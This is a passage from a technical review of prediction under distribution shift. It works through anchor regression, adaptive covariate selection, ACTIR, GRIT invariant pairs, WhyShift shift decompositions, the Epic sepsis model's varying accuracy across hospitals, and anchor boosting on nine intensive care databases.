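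In their example, the target is the sum of two causes and some noise, $Y := C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, but the analyst observes only $C_2$. A further input, $X := C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, serves as a proxy for $C_1$. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor from $C_2$ alone is $C_2$ itself, which leaves $C_1 + \varepsilon_Y$ unexplained and has an error of 2. With both inputs, the best predictor in training is $1.5C_2 + 0.5X$. Its residual is $0.5C_1 + \varepsilon_Y - 0.5\varepsilon_X$, so its error is $0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5$. Keeping these coefficients at deployment gives the following errors:

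| Change at deployment | $C_2$ only | $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ moves by $\delta$ | $2+\delta^2$ | $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ |
| Noise of variance $w$ added to $C_2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance $w$ added to $X$ | 2 | $1.5 + w/4$ |

The proxy becomes harmful only when noise with a variance above 2 is added to $X$. When the hidden cause shifts, the proxy becomes more valuable, and the predictor restricted to the observed cause does worst. If these are the only possible changes, the deployer can decide whether to keep $X$ using only unlabelled inputs. The variance of $X$ normally exceeds that of $C_2$ by 2, and added noise in $X$ widens this gap. The deployer should drop $X$ when the gap exceeds 4.

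Environment-adaptive covariate selection learns such rules from data. It fits one predictor for each candidate subset of inputs, using all the training data. For each training environment, it then records each predictor's error and a summary of the inputs, such as their means, variances and correlations. Finally, it trains a selector that uses the summary to choose a subset or a weighted average of the predictors. At deployment, the selector needs only the summary of the new inputs. Some training environments must contain a broken proxy, or the selector can't learn when to drop one.

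Reducing the weight on a noisy input can work better than dropping it. With noise of variance 2 in $X$, both predictors have an error of 2, but reducing the weight on $X$ from 1/2 to 1/4 and adjusting the weight on $C_2$ to match would lower the error to 1.75. Zuo and Wang therefore also tested a contextual predictor, whose coefficients all vary with the summary. In simulations of the example, its error was 1.81, compared with 2.11 for their own method. But adding eight irrelevant inputs raised its error to 3.02, and theirs only to 2.15. The contextual predictor also did worse when the test shifts were much stronger than those in training, because it had to extrapolate.

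### Bicycle rentals and census incomes

Zuo and Wang applied both methods to the Washington bicycle data that Rothenhäusler and colleagues had used, treating each of 730 days as an environment. They also predicted the logarithm of income from census records, with US states and Puerto Rico as environments. The table shows mean squared errors in held-out environments.

| Method | Bicycle rentals | Census income |
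|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Environment-adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bicycle data, adapting the choice of inputs reduced the pooled error by 4 percent and adapting the coefficients reduced it by 13 percent. Cross-validation chose $\gamma = 1$ for anchor regression, which is the same as pooling. Invariant causal prediction found no stable subset of the weather variables, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. However, each day's summary covers all of its hours, so an operator who wanted a prediction in the morning would first need to forecast the rest of the day's weather.

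The improvement on the census data was only 0.4 percent, which is small relative to the differences between groups of states. The same data also show the danger of adapting too freely. With simple averages and proportions in place of the learned summary, the contextual predictor's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for pooling. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. Environment-adaptive selection had an error of 0.89 there, since it can only choose among fixed predictors or shrink their coefficients.

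### Shifts that look the same without labels

Now suppose that noise can also be added to the hidden cause $C_1$. Like noise in $X$, this increases the variance of $X$ by $w$ and changes nothing else about the observed inputs. All the variables are normally distributed, so the two shifts produce exactly the same distribution of $C_2$ and $X$. But the noise now affects $Y$ too, which makes $X$ more informative. With $w = 6$, the errors are:

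| Source of the noise | $C_2$ only | $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Added to $X$ | 2 | 3 |
| Added to $C_1$ | 8 | 3 |

Any rule based only on unlabelled inputs, including the contextual predictor, must treat the two situations alike, so it can't make the best choice in both. The correction $2X - t$ in the running example fails for the same reason when the shift acts on the confounder.

Zuo and Wang give conditions under which the problem doesn't arise in linear models. Any two possible shifts that change the means and covariances of the inputs in the same way must also change the mean of the target and its covariances with the inputs in the same way. Shifts in observed inputs alone always satisfy this, so the difficulty comes from unobserved causes. Stable Feature Boosting avoids the problem by assuming that the distribution of $Y$ given $C_2$ stays the same. Noise in $C_1$ changes this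 distribution, so the assumption rules it out.

A deployer who can't rule out either shift must again choose a single predictor for the worst case. In this example, that predictor keeps the proxy, because its largest error is 3, compared with 8 without the proxy.

### What a few labels add

Labels can distinguish shifts that look the same from the inputs alone. In the example with $w = 6$, the predictor based on $C_2$ has an error of either 2 or 8, depending on the shift, and its average squared error on ten labelled cases would identify the right shift more than 90% of the time.

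Jiang and Veitch designed a method, ACTIR, to make good use of so few labels. It learns an invariant predictor $g(X)$ and a separate representation $h(X)$ of the unstable information. In environment $e$, the predicted logit is

$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X).$$

Only the linear map $M^e$ changes between environments, so the deployer has few numbers to estimate. To separate stable from unstable information, the training objective penalizes dependence between $g(X)$ and the correction, given the label. Stable Feature Boosting requires the same kind of conditional independence.

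On Colored MNIST, ten labelled test images raised ACTIR's accuracy from 70.3 to 85.3 percent. With the same images, IRM stayed at about 60 percent because it had discarded most of the information about colour, and the pooled model stayed at about 27 percent even though its representation contained colour. Ten labels can be enough here because the deployer mainly has to learn that the colours have reversed. If colour disagrees with the label 90 percent of the time, the chance that it disagrees in at least six of ten images is above 99 percent. A subtler change would take more labels to detect.

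ACTIR assumes that the label causes the inputs and that only the distribution of a hidden confounder changes between environments. In Eastwood and colleagues' simulation where the stable input caused the label instead, ACTIR's invariant predictor was only 43.5 percent accurate, compared with 69.6 percent for IRM. On real images from Camelyon17, Jiang and Veitch reported 77.7 percent for ACTIR before adaptation and 70.8 percent for pooling. But Eastwood and colleagues later raised the pooled figure to 90.2 percent with a lower learning rate and earlier stopping, though they did not retune ACTIR.

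The approaches differ in what they ask of the deployer:

| Approach | Data needed at deployment | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Feature Boosting | Many unlabelled cases | A stable predictor with accurate probabilities, and unstable features independent of the stable ones given the label |
| CoPA | Labels paired with the variable behind the instability | The label and that variable produce the inputs in the same way everywhere |
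| GPA | Unlabelled cases | As for CoPA, plus accurate probabilities |
| Environment-adaptive selection | A batch of unlabelled cases | Training environments with broken proxies, and shifts that the inputs can tell apart |
| ACTIR | A few labelled cases | The label causes the inputs, and only a hidden confounder's distribution changes |

With many labelled cases, a deployer can refit the whole model, as Londschien and colleagues did for intensive care patients. But all of these methods need data from the new environment. A hospital's first patients need predictions before that data is available, so the deployer still has to choose a fixed predictor for them and decide how stable it should be.

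## Whether future shifts resemble the shifts seen in training

Someone who must choose a predictor before deployment knows little about future environments except what the training environments suggest. Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions that the anchor moved during training, and a larger γ adds no new directions. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) work out the best guarantee that any method can give when deployment brings a shift in a new direction.

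### Several causal models fit the same data

Suppose the training data in the running example come from a single hospital, where $A$ is always 0. Least squares then gives a coefficient of 2 and an error of 3. The causal coefficient β is 1, but $X$ and $Y$ would have the same variances and covariance if β were 2 and there were no confounding, or if β were −2 and the confounding were much stronger.

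The models disagree about what happens when $X$ shifts by $t$. The target moves by $\beta t$ and the prediction $bX$ moves by $bt$, so the error is

$$3 + 2(b-2)^2 + (\beta - b)^2t^2.$$

The first two terms are the error in the training hospital, which the analyst can measure, but the last depends on β. For $b = 2$ and $t = 1$, the error is 3 if β is 2, 4 if β is 1, and 19 if β is −2. The analyst therefore knows the deployment error only within limits, which statisticians call partial identification. Even these limits require an outside assumption, because β could otherwise be any size. Kostin and colleagues assume that the vector of causal coefficients has length at most $C$, which the analyst chooses.

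They define the worst-case robust risk of a predictor as its largest error over all permitted shifts and all models that fit the training data. With $C = 2$ in the example, the worst model has a β of size 2 with the opposite sign to $b$. For shifts of size up to $t$, the worst-case robust risk is

$$3 + 2(b-2)^2 + t^2(2 + |b|)^2.$$

The best coefficient is $(4-2t^2)/(2+t^2)$ until $t^2$ reaches 2, and zero from then on.

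| Largest shift, $t$ | Best coefficient | Its guaranteed error | Guaranteed error of $b = 2$ | Guaranteed error of $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 6.56 | 7 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 13.67 | 19 | 14 |
| $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ | 0 | 19 | 35 | 23 |
| 2 | 0 | 27 | 67 | 41 |

The causal coefficient, 1, has an error of 5 at every shift, but an analyst with data from only one hospital cannot know that. With one hospital, anchor regression has no differences between hospitals to penalize, so it returns a coefficient of 2 for every γ.

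### The best predictor along new directions

The general result covers any number of inputs and environments in a linear model where shifts move only the inputs, never the target or the confounder. The training environments reveal the causal coefficients along the directions in which they moved the inputs. Call this part $\beta_{\text{seen}}$. The remaining part, α, could be any vector perpendicular to those directions, up to a length of

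$$C_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert\beta_{\text{seen}}\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose that the mean square of the deployment shift is at most $\gamma M$ in the seen directions, where $M$ describes the training shifts, and at most $\gamma'$ in each of several new directions. Let the columns of $R$ be these new directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1. As in the example, the error equals the error without a shift, $R_0(b)$, plus a term for the gap between $b$ and the causal coefficients. That term splits into a seen part and a new part:

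$$\gamma(\beta_{\text{seen}} - b)^\top M(\beta_{\text{seen}} - b) + \gamma'\lVert R^\top(\alpha - b)\rVert^2.$$

The new part is largest when α has its full length and points in the opposite direction to $b$'s component along the new directions. The worst-case robust risk is therefore

$$R_0(b) + \gamma(\beta_{\text{seen}} - b)^\top M(\beta_{\text{seen}} - b) + \gamma'\big(C_{\text{new}} + \lVert R^\top b\rVert\big)^2.$$

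With $\gamma' = 0$ and $M$ built from differences in averages, this is the anchor regression objective. When $\gamma'$ is large, the best predictor has no component along the new directions, so its predictions ignore movement of the inputs in those directions. Kostin and colleagues call this abstaining, although the predictor still makes a prediction for every patient. When $\gamma'$ is smaller, the best predictor uses some of the information in those directions.

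Abstaining cannot stop the error from growing, because the target may still move with the inputs. The best error that any method can guarantee eventually rises by $C_{\text{new}}^2$ per unit of $\gamma'$. The guaranteed errors of pooling and anchor regression rise faster, unless their coefficients along the new directions are zero. In the example, the rates are 4 for abstaining and 16 for least squares.

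This guarantee can be very cautious. If β is 1 and $t = 2$, the abstaining predictor has an error of 15, compared with 7 for least squares. A little knowledge of the subject may help more. An analyst who knows that β lies between 0 and 2 should choose $b = 1$ for shifts of up to 2, and the guaranteed error falls from 27 to 9.

### How the ranking of methods changes

Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on gene-expression data from human cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined 10,691 unmodified cells with 20 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three input genes. The share of test cells from experiments that suppressed one of the other two input genes ranged from 0% to 100%.

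When the test data contained no new direction, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once some test cells came from new directions, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The predictor that minimizes the worst-case robust risk then did better than all three, and its lead grew with the share of such cells. Its error also changed little as the shifts became stronger. Kostin and colleagues set γ to 50 for anchor regression and DRIG, and a smaller value would have kept anchor regression closer to least squares. The results are therefore evidence against strong protection in the wrong direction more than against bounded methods in general.

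The reversal probably occurs because protecting against shifts in one direction can make the predictor rely more on another. Suppose $Y := H + \varepsilon_Y$, and two inputs each measure $H$ with noise of variance 1. In training, an anchor of variance 1 moves only the first input. The pooled predictor gives the inputs weights of 0.2 and 0.4. As γ grows, the anchor regression weights approach 0 and 0.5, so the predictor relies more on the second input. If that input shifts by $t$ at deployment, the shift adds $0.25t^2$ to the mean squared error, compared with $0.16t^2$ for the pooled predictor.

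### Learning from examples of irrelevant variation

Information about directions can also come from outside the training environments. For example, someone building a bird classifier can photograph the same bird against two backgrounds, and the difference between the photos shows the model a kind of variation to ignore. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) call such examples invariant pairs and analyse how many a learner needs and of what kind.

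They start from fixed features produced by a pretrained network and assume that these divide into stable directions and unstable ones, $U$. The probability of each label given the stable part must be the same in every environment. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and logistic loss, they prove that

$$\text{deployment error} \le \text{training error} + C(w) + \rho\,\lVert P_U w\rVert.$$

The term $C(w)$ is the effect of a change in how common different stable features are, for example if the new location has more seabirds. In the last term, ρ is the size of the shift in the unstable directions. The factor $\lVert P_U w\rVert$ is the length of the part of $w$ that lies along those directions, and it measures how sensitive the classifier is to the shift.

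The last term is derived by keeping each example's label and stable features fixed while moving its unstable features to where they would be at deployment. If the features move by Δ, the classifier's score changes by $w^\top\Delta$, and the logistic loss changes by no more than the score does. The average change in loss is therefore at most ρ times the sensitivity. The deployer usually can't control the size of the shift but can reduce the sensitivity, and doesn't need to estimate ρ if the sensitivity is zero. A classifier with zero sensitivity may still lose accuracy, since the unstable features were informative in training.

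GRIT (Geometric Robustness Invariant Training) estimates the unstable directions from the pairs. It computes the difference between the two members of each pair, finds the $r$ directions in which these differences vary most, and removes those directions from the features before training. This works only if the pairs together vary in every unstable direction (coverage) and do not lead the method to remove stable directions (precision).

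Suppose background and camera angle are unstable and bill shape is stable. The differences have a variance of 4 along the background direction, 0.5 along the bill-shape direction because the bird sometimes turned its head, and only 0.1 along the camera-angle direction because the photographer rarely changed the angle. With $r = 2$, GRIT removes background and bill shape, so it discards useful information and remains sensitive to camera angle.

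Bai and colleagues prove that, with unlimited pairs, the method finds exactly the right directions if and only if the differences vary more in every unstable direction than in any stable one and are uncorrelated between stable and unstable directions. Random noise that is equally strong in all directions satisfies both conditions on average, but it makes estimates from finitely many pairs less accurate. With enough pairs, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ pairs, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound also depends on the weakest unstable direction, so a thousand more background pairs would not fix the problem with camera angle.

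If $r$ is too small, at least one unstable direction remains. For any classifier that uses such a direction, Bai and colleagues construct deployment environments where it gets nearly every prediction wrong, even though the stable features and labels are distributed as in training.

On a version of Colored MNIST with 256 pairs that showed the same digit in both colours, GRIT raised the test accuracy of ordinary training from 17.0 to 67.9 percent. Penalising differences between the model's predictions for the two images in each pair gave 57.2 percent. Across two datasets and eight training objectives, GRIT improved the average result every time and beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons.

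The test of coverage used UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car in the training data. The table gives GRIT's accuracy when only one of these correlations changes, and in the worst of eight groups.

| Pairs used | Background changes | Object changes | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 that vary the background | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
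| 128 of each type | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 |
| 256 that vary the object | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 |

With background pairs alone, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 68.4 percent when the object changed. This fits the calculation with two noisy inputs, since a classifier that can no longer use the background should rely more on the object. The mixture protected against both changes with the same number of pairs. But the researchers knew which two factors would change and built the pairs to match. They also chose settings by accuracy in the worst validation group, and the advantage of mixing was smaller when validation data resembled the training data. Invariant pairs can protect against a direction of change that no training environment contained, but only if the designer anticipates it.

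### What real shifts look like

How often deployment brings shifts unlike those seen in training is an empirical question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied part of it in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using WhyShift, a benchmark built from US census and traffic data. They asked whether accuracy falls in a new place because the inputs are distributed differently or because the same inputs go with different outcomes.

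To separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relationship between inputs and target, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). The method reweights the data from both places toward the kinds of people found in both. Any difference in the model's error on this shared population comes from the changed relationship, and the rest of the fall in accuracy comes from the changed inputs.

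The table shows the seven examples they selected. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts accuracy at the new place from training accuracy, measured as the share of variation it explains across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Due to a changed relationship | Explained by training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
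| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

When accuracy fell by more than 8 points between two places, a changed relationship between inputs and outcome accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2 percent of pairs, and over 60 percent of it in 70.2 percent. Liu and colleagues give 169 as both the number of these pairs and the number of all pairs in the seven settings, so it is unclear how common such large falls are. Changed inputs accounted for most of the fall only in the shift over time and in the constructed example. One shift over time is not enough to show that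 changes from one year to the next are usually milder than changes from one state to another.

A 2025 revision of the WhyShift study, with 172 pairs from eight datasets, again found that changed relationships between inputs and labels were the most common kind of shift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, reached the same conclusion from 7,650 state-to-state pairs in three census datasets. They contrast this with images, where changed inputs dominate because a picture usually contains everything a person needs to label it. A census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income.

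These results count against Nastl and Hardt's explanation for why using every feature worked, which was that people with identical features have the same chance of each outcome in every environment. But the high percentages apply only to pairs with large falls in accuracy, and Nastl and Hardt's tasks may have involved milder shifts. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which introduced most of those tasks, found that accuracy in new environments rose roughly in line with training accuracy. In the WhyShift data, this pattern was weak wherever the relationship between features and outcomes had changed substantially.

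The relationship between inputs and target can change without a change in mechanism or a shift in a new direction. When $X$ shifts by $t$ in the running example, the best prediction changes from $2X$ to $2X - t$. The WhyShift analysis would count this as a changed relationship, although the equation for $Y$ is the same and anchor regression protects against the shift if $X$ also shifted in training. The 87.2 percent therefore includes an unknown number of shifts that bounded methods could handle. A more direct check is to leave out one training environment at a time and measure how much of its difference in average inputs lies outside the directions that the others span. A deployer with unlabelled inputs can do the same for the new environment, although this would miss shifts that act only on the target.

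Sometimes accuracy falls because the model omits a relevant variable. When Liu and colleagues added people's ability to speak English to the income model, the fall in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Californians also differ in this ability, so the training population already contained the relevant variation.

### What to do when the direction is new

Shifts in directions not seen in training weaken the case for full invariance when the invariant relationships were inferred from the training data alone. A relationship may look stable in that data only because nothing disturbed it. The case still holds when the causes are known from experiments or an understanding of the process, since the causal predictor's guarantee does not depend on which directions varied in training.

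To guard against shifts in directions not seen in training, bounded methods need a separate penalty with its own strength $\gamma'$ and an assumed limit on the causal coefficients. Raising $\gamma$ instead can increase reliance on inputs that did not shift in training.

That penalty gives advocates of heavier regularization a better argument than they had before. Expanding it gives

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\text{new}} + \lVert R^\top b\rVert\big)^2 = \gamma' C_{\text{new}}^2 + 2\gamma' C_{\text{new}}\lVert R^\top b\rVert + \gamma'\lVert R^\top b\rVert^2.$$

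The last term is a ridge penalty, and the middle term can shrink the coefficients along the new directions to zero. This justification for shrinkage does not require the confounding to have a random direction. But the right amount of shrinkage depends on the expected size of the new shift, which cross-validation on the training data cannot estimate. The penalty should apply only to the new directions, because the training data indicate what the coefficients should be in the others.

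Using every feature remains reasonable if new shifts will be small. In the single-hospital example, least squares has a worst-case error of 7 for shifts of up to $t = 0.5$, compared with 6.56 for the best coefficient. At $t = 2$, the errors are 67 and 27.

Re-learning at deployment becomes more valuable, but it needs labels. In the same example, the deployer can learn $t$ but not β from unlabelled inputs, and so cannot tell how far the target has moved. With ten labelled patients, the deployer can keep the coefficient 2 and add the average of $Y - 2X$ over those patients, which gives an expected error of $3 + 3/10 = 3.3$ for any $t$ and any β. Without labels, the best guaranteed error is 6.56 for shifts of up to 0.5 and 27 for shifts of up to 2.

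Zeng and colleagues found a similar benefit in census data. They trained a small neural network on a language model's numerical representations of the records, then adjusted it with 32 labelled examples from the new state and used another 32 to choose settings. For predicting public insurance coverage, the adjustment improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the worst 500. Splitting the 64 labels this way worked better on two of the three datasets than using them all to choose settings.

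## Clinical prediction when hospitals change their practice

Researchers have tried pooling, invariance methods, bounded protection and local re-learning on similar hospital records, so these choices can be compared on real shifts. The records show how ill a patient is, and also what the staff suspected and did about it. A doctor's suspicion is a very informative feature but an unstable one, because doctors elsewhere may respond to the same suspicion differently.

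### How local practice enters the data

Treatment policy is the most familiar source of instability, as in the earlier example of a drug whose dose depends on how sick the patient is. Londschien and colleagues cite vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. That effect should be the same everywhere, but the drugs' correlation with death depends on how freely a hospital prescribes them.

Test ordering has a similar effect. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital whose rules prescribe certain tests whenever staff suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model trained there can learn to predict sepsis from the test orders instead of from signs of the disease. Suppose that 5 percent of patients develop sepsis, and that one hospital orders blood cultures for 80 percent of them but only 5 percent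 of other patients. A patient with a culture order then has a 46 percent chance of sepsis. If a second hospital orders cultures for the same share of sepsis patients but, as a routine precaution, for 40 percent of the others, a patient with an order has a chance of under 10 percent. A model that learned the first hospital's pattern would overestimate this patient's risk almost fivefold.

Leaving treatments and orders out of a model doesn't fully remove its dependence on hospital practice. Rockenschaub and colleagues used no data on medication or procedures, but their networks received a marker for each missing measurement. These markers show which tests the staff chose to run.

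Record systems also differ. The Boston hospital that supplies the data for the MIMIC databases changed its intensive care software in 2008, and two Chinese databases contain very few readings of mean arterial blood pressure. A missing value may therefore reflect a doctor's judgment in one database and a software setting in another.

Admission rules determine which patients appear in the data. In the data Rockenschaub and colleagues used to predict death, the death rate was 15.8 percent in an Amsterdam unit that mainly admitted surgical patients and 5.5 percent in a large American database of mainly medical patients.

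When the outcome is an admission decision, local rules are part of the mechanism that produces it. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models had done very well on data from many institutions but did much worse at a single hospital, where models built locally by the same method performed excellently. The likely reason is that a child's place of care depends on the number of beds, the available staff and local protocols. Using causal predictors does not protect a model against changes in these factors.

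### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented failure involves a sepsis warning system from Epic Systems, whose record software serves about half of US patients. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalized logistic regression that used antibiotics as predictors, although doctors usually give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

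Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome receives a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a value of 0.63 in close to 40,000 hospitalizations there in 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis.

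A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system helps explain the result. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives an AUROC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The shift here is between two moments in the same patient's stay. Once doctors have acted, the record contains tests and treatments that are strong clues, but a warning is most useful before then.

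The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 cannot be attributed to local practice alone, because the Michigan researchers also used a different definition of sepsis and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applying one definition to 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so some of this variation may reflect patients who are harder to predict.

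The second version of Epic's sepsis model is an ensemble of decision trees that each health system tunes on its own past patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 in the same four systems, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's inputs include medication and procedures. Epic therefore kept features that depend on local practice and re-estimated their relationship to sepsis at each site. Wong and colleagues could not determine how much the local tuning contributed, because every site had tuned its model.

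Even the tuned model needed different alert thresholds in different places. On a scale from 0 to 100, detecting 60 percent of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. With each site's own threshold, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. More than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

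A sepsis model can perform well in a new hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters in another health system's emergency departments and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960.

### Nine intensive care databases

The largest test of bounded protection in medicine, by Londschien and colleagues, covers 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine databases on three continents. They predicted whether patients would have circulatory failure within 8 hours and whether they would have acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They also predicted the logarithms of blood lactate 4 hours ahead and blood creatinine 24 hours ahead. Lactate rises in circulatory failure, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Each model used 100 to 200 features that summarize the patient's recent history, including treatments and how often staff took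 each measurement.

They divided the databases in advance into six core ones and three that they expected to be very different:

| Group | Database | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Core | eICU, 207 US hospitals | Mostly adults |
| Core | MIMIC-III (older records) and MIMIC-IV, Boston | Mostly adults; MIMIC-III includes newborns |
| Core | AUMCdb (Amsterdam), HiRID (Switzerland), SICdb (Salzburg) | Adults |
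| Very different | NWICU, 12 hospitals around Chicago | Adults, with sparser measurements |
| Very different | PICdb, a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | Children |
| Very different | Zigong, China | Patients with a suspected infection |

They tested on each of the six core databases after training on the other five, and on each of the three different databases after training on all six core ones. This imitates an analyst who builds a model for general adult units and would not think to include a children's hospital.

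Some of these shifts go beyond what anchor regression covers. Blood pressure readings are so rare in PICdb and Zigong that the researchers had to count patients without a reading as free of circulatory failure if they met the other conditions. The yes-or-no target therefore has a slightly different meaning there. Lactate and creatinine do not have this problem, so they are a cleaner test.

### Anchor boosting

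Linear models can miss interactions between clinical variables, so Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which applies the anchor regression objective to decision trees. Ordinary boosting builds a predictor from many small trees. Each new tree predicts the current residuals, and the algorithm adds a fraction of that tree's output, usually a tenth, to the running prediction.

Anchor boosting changes what the trees predict. For patient $i$ in database $e$, with current prediction $f_i$ and average residual $\bar r_e$ in that database, the new tree's target is

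$$(y_i - f_i) + (\gamma - 1)\,\bar r_e.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the target is the ordinary residual. With $\gamma = 4$, a patient with a residual of 1, in a database with an average residual of 0.5, has a target of $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. The trees therefore rely mainly on features that can remove errors shared by a whole database.

The algorithm must then choose a value for each leaf, the group of patients who receive the same output from a tree. Ordinary boosting would use the average target in the leaf, which is too large here. Suppose a leaf contains exactly the patients of one database, whose predictions are too low by $r$ on average. The right correction is $r$, but the average target is $\gamma r$. With $\gamma = 50$ and a step of one tenth, the algorithm would add $5r$, and the error would change from $r$ to $-4r$, then to $16r$, and so on.

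Anchor boosting avoids this by solving for all the leaf values together. Let $M$ be the matrix that records which patient is in which leaf, and let $u$ be the vector of targets. The leaf values are

$$\big(M^\top\big[I + (\gamma-1)P_A\big]M\big)^{-1}M^\top u.$$

For squared error, these values exactly minimize the anchor objective for the given tree. They must be solved for jointly because changing one leaf's value alters the average residual of every database with patients in that leaf, which changes the best values for other leaves. An earlier version of the algorithm without this joint solution diverged for every $\gamma$ of 50 or more, even with tiny step sizes.

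No worst-case theorem covers anchor boosting at finite $\gamma$. But trees have one built-in safeguard, since their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data. A linear model keeps extrapolating, which helps if the relationship is linear but can cause large errors if it is not.

### What protection gained

For creatinine, anchor boosting with $\gamma$ above 1 reduced squared error by around 1 percent in eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by around 3 percent in the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1 to 3 percent in SICdb, Zigong and the children's hospital. For acute kidney injury, boosting improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure for rare events, by about 1 percent in some databases and 4 percent in the children's hospital. Other databases showed no clear gain. These figures come from curves of test error at each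 $\gamma$, so they indicate what a good choice of $\gamma$ could achieve.

Some patients are much harder to predict than others, which makes errors hard to compare between databases and the importance of a 1 percent gain hard to judge. Londschien and colleagues therefore asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. They trained models on random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target database, repeated this 20 times and took the median performance.

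Some of the small gains were large when measured in local patients. Protection roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the external model, for boosting on MIMIC-III and for linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. So if the pooled external model performed as well as a local model trained on 2,000 patients, the protected one would match a local model trained on about 4,000. A small gain can equal this many patients because learning curves flatten, and late in the curve it takes many more patients to reduce the error by another percent.

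The children's hospital, by contrast, had the largest percentage gain, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the external models for creatinine. Its learning curve is still steep at that sample size, so only a few more local patients would give the same 3 percent gain. Protection helped there, but collecting a small amount of local data would have helped more.

### Choosing γ for a hospital nobody has seen

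Londschien and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by leaving out one training database at a time and averaging the error on the databases left out. This procedure usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for another core database but too small for the three very different ones. The procedure only measures how much the core databases differ from one another, and a children's hospital differs from them much more.

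Choosing the $\gamma$ that minimizes the error in the worst database, instead of the average error, does not solve this. The error in that database may be high because its patients' outcomes are hard to predict, not because the shift is large.

An analyst could also set $\gamma$ from prior knowledge of how large the shift will be, as the theory recommends. But in the linear models, the best $\gamma$ depended on $\lambda$, the strength of an ordinary penalty on large coefficients. When $\lambda$ increased tenfold, the best $\gamma$ fell by a factor of about ten. The same expected shift therefore calls for a different $\gamma$ when $\lambda$ changes, and analysts usually choose $\lambda$ for other reasons.

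The running example helps to explain the direction of this effect. With a ridge penalty added, the anchor regression coefficient becomes

$$b = \frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2+\lambda}.$$

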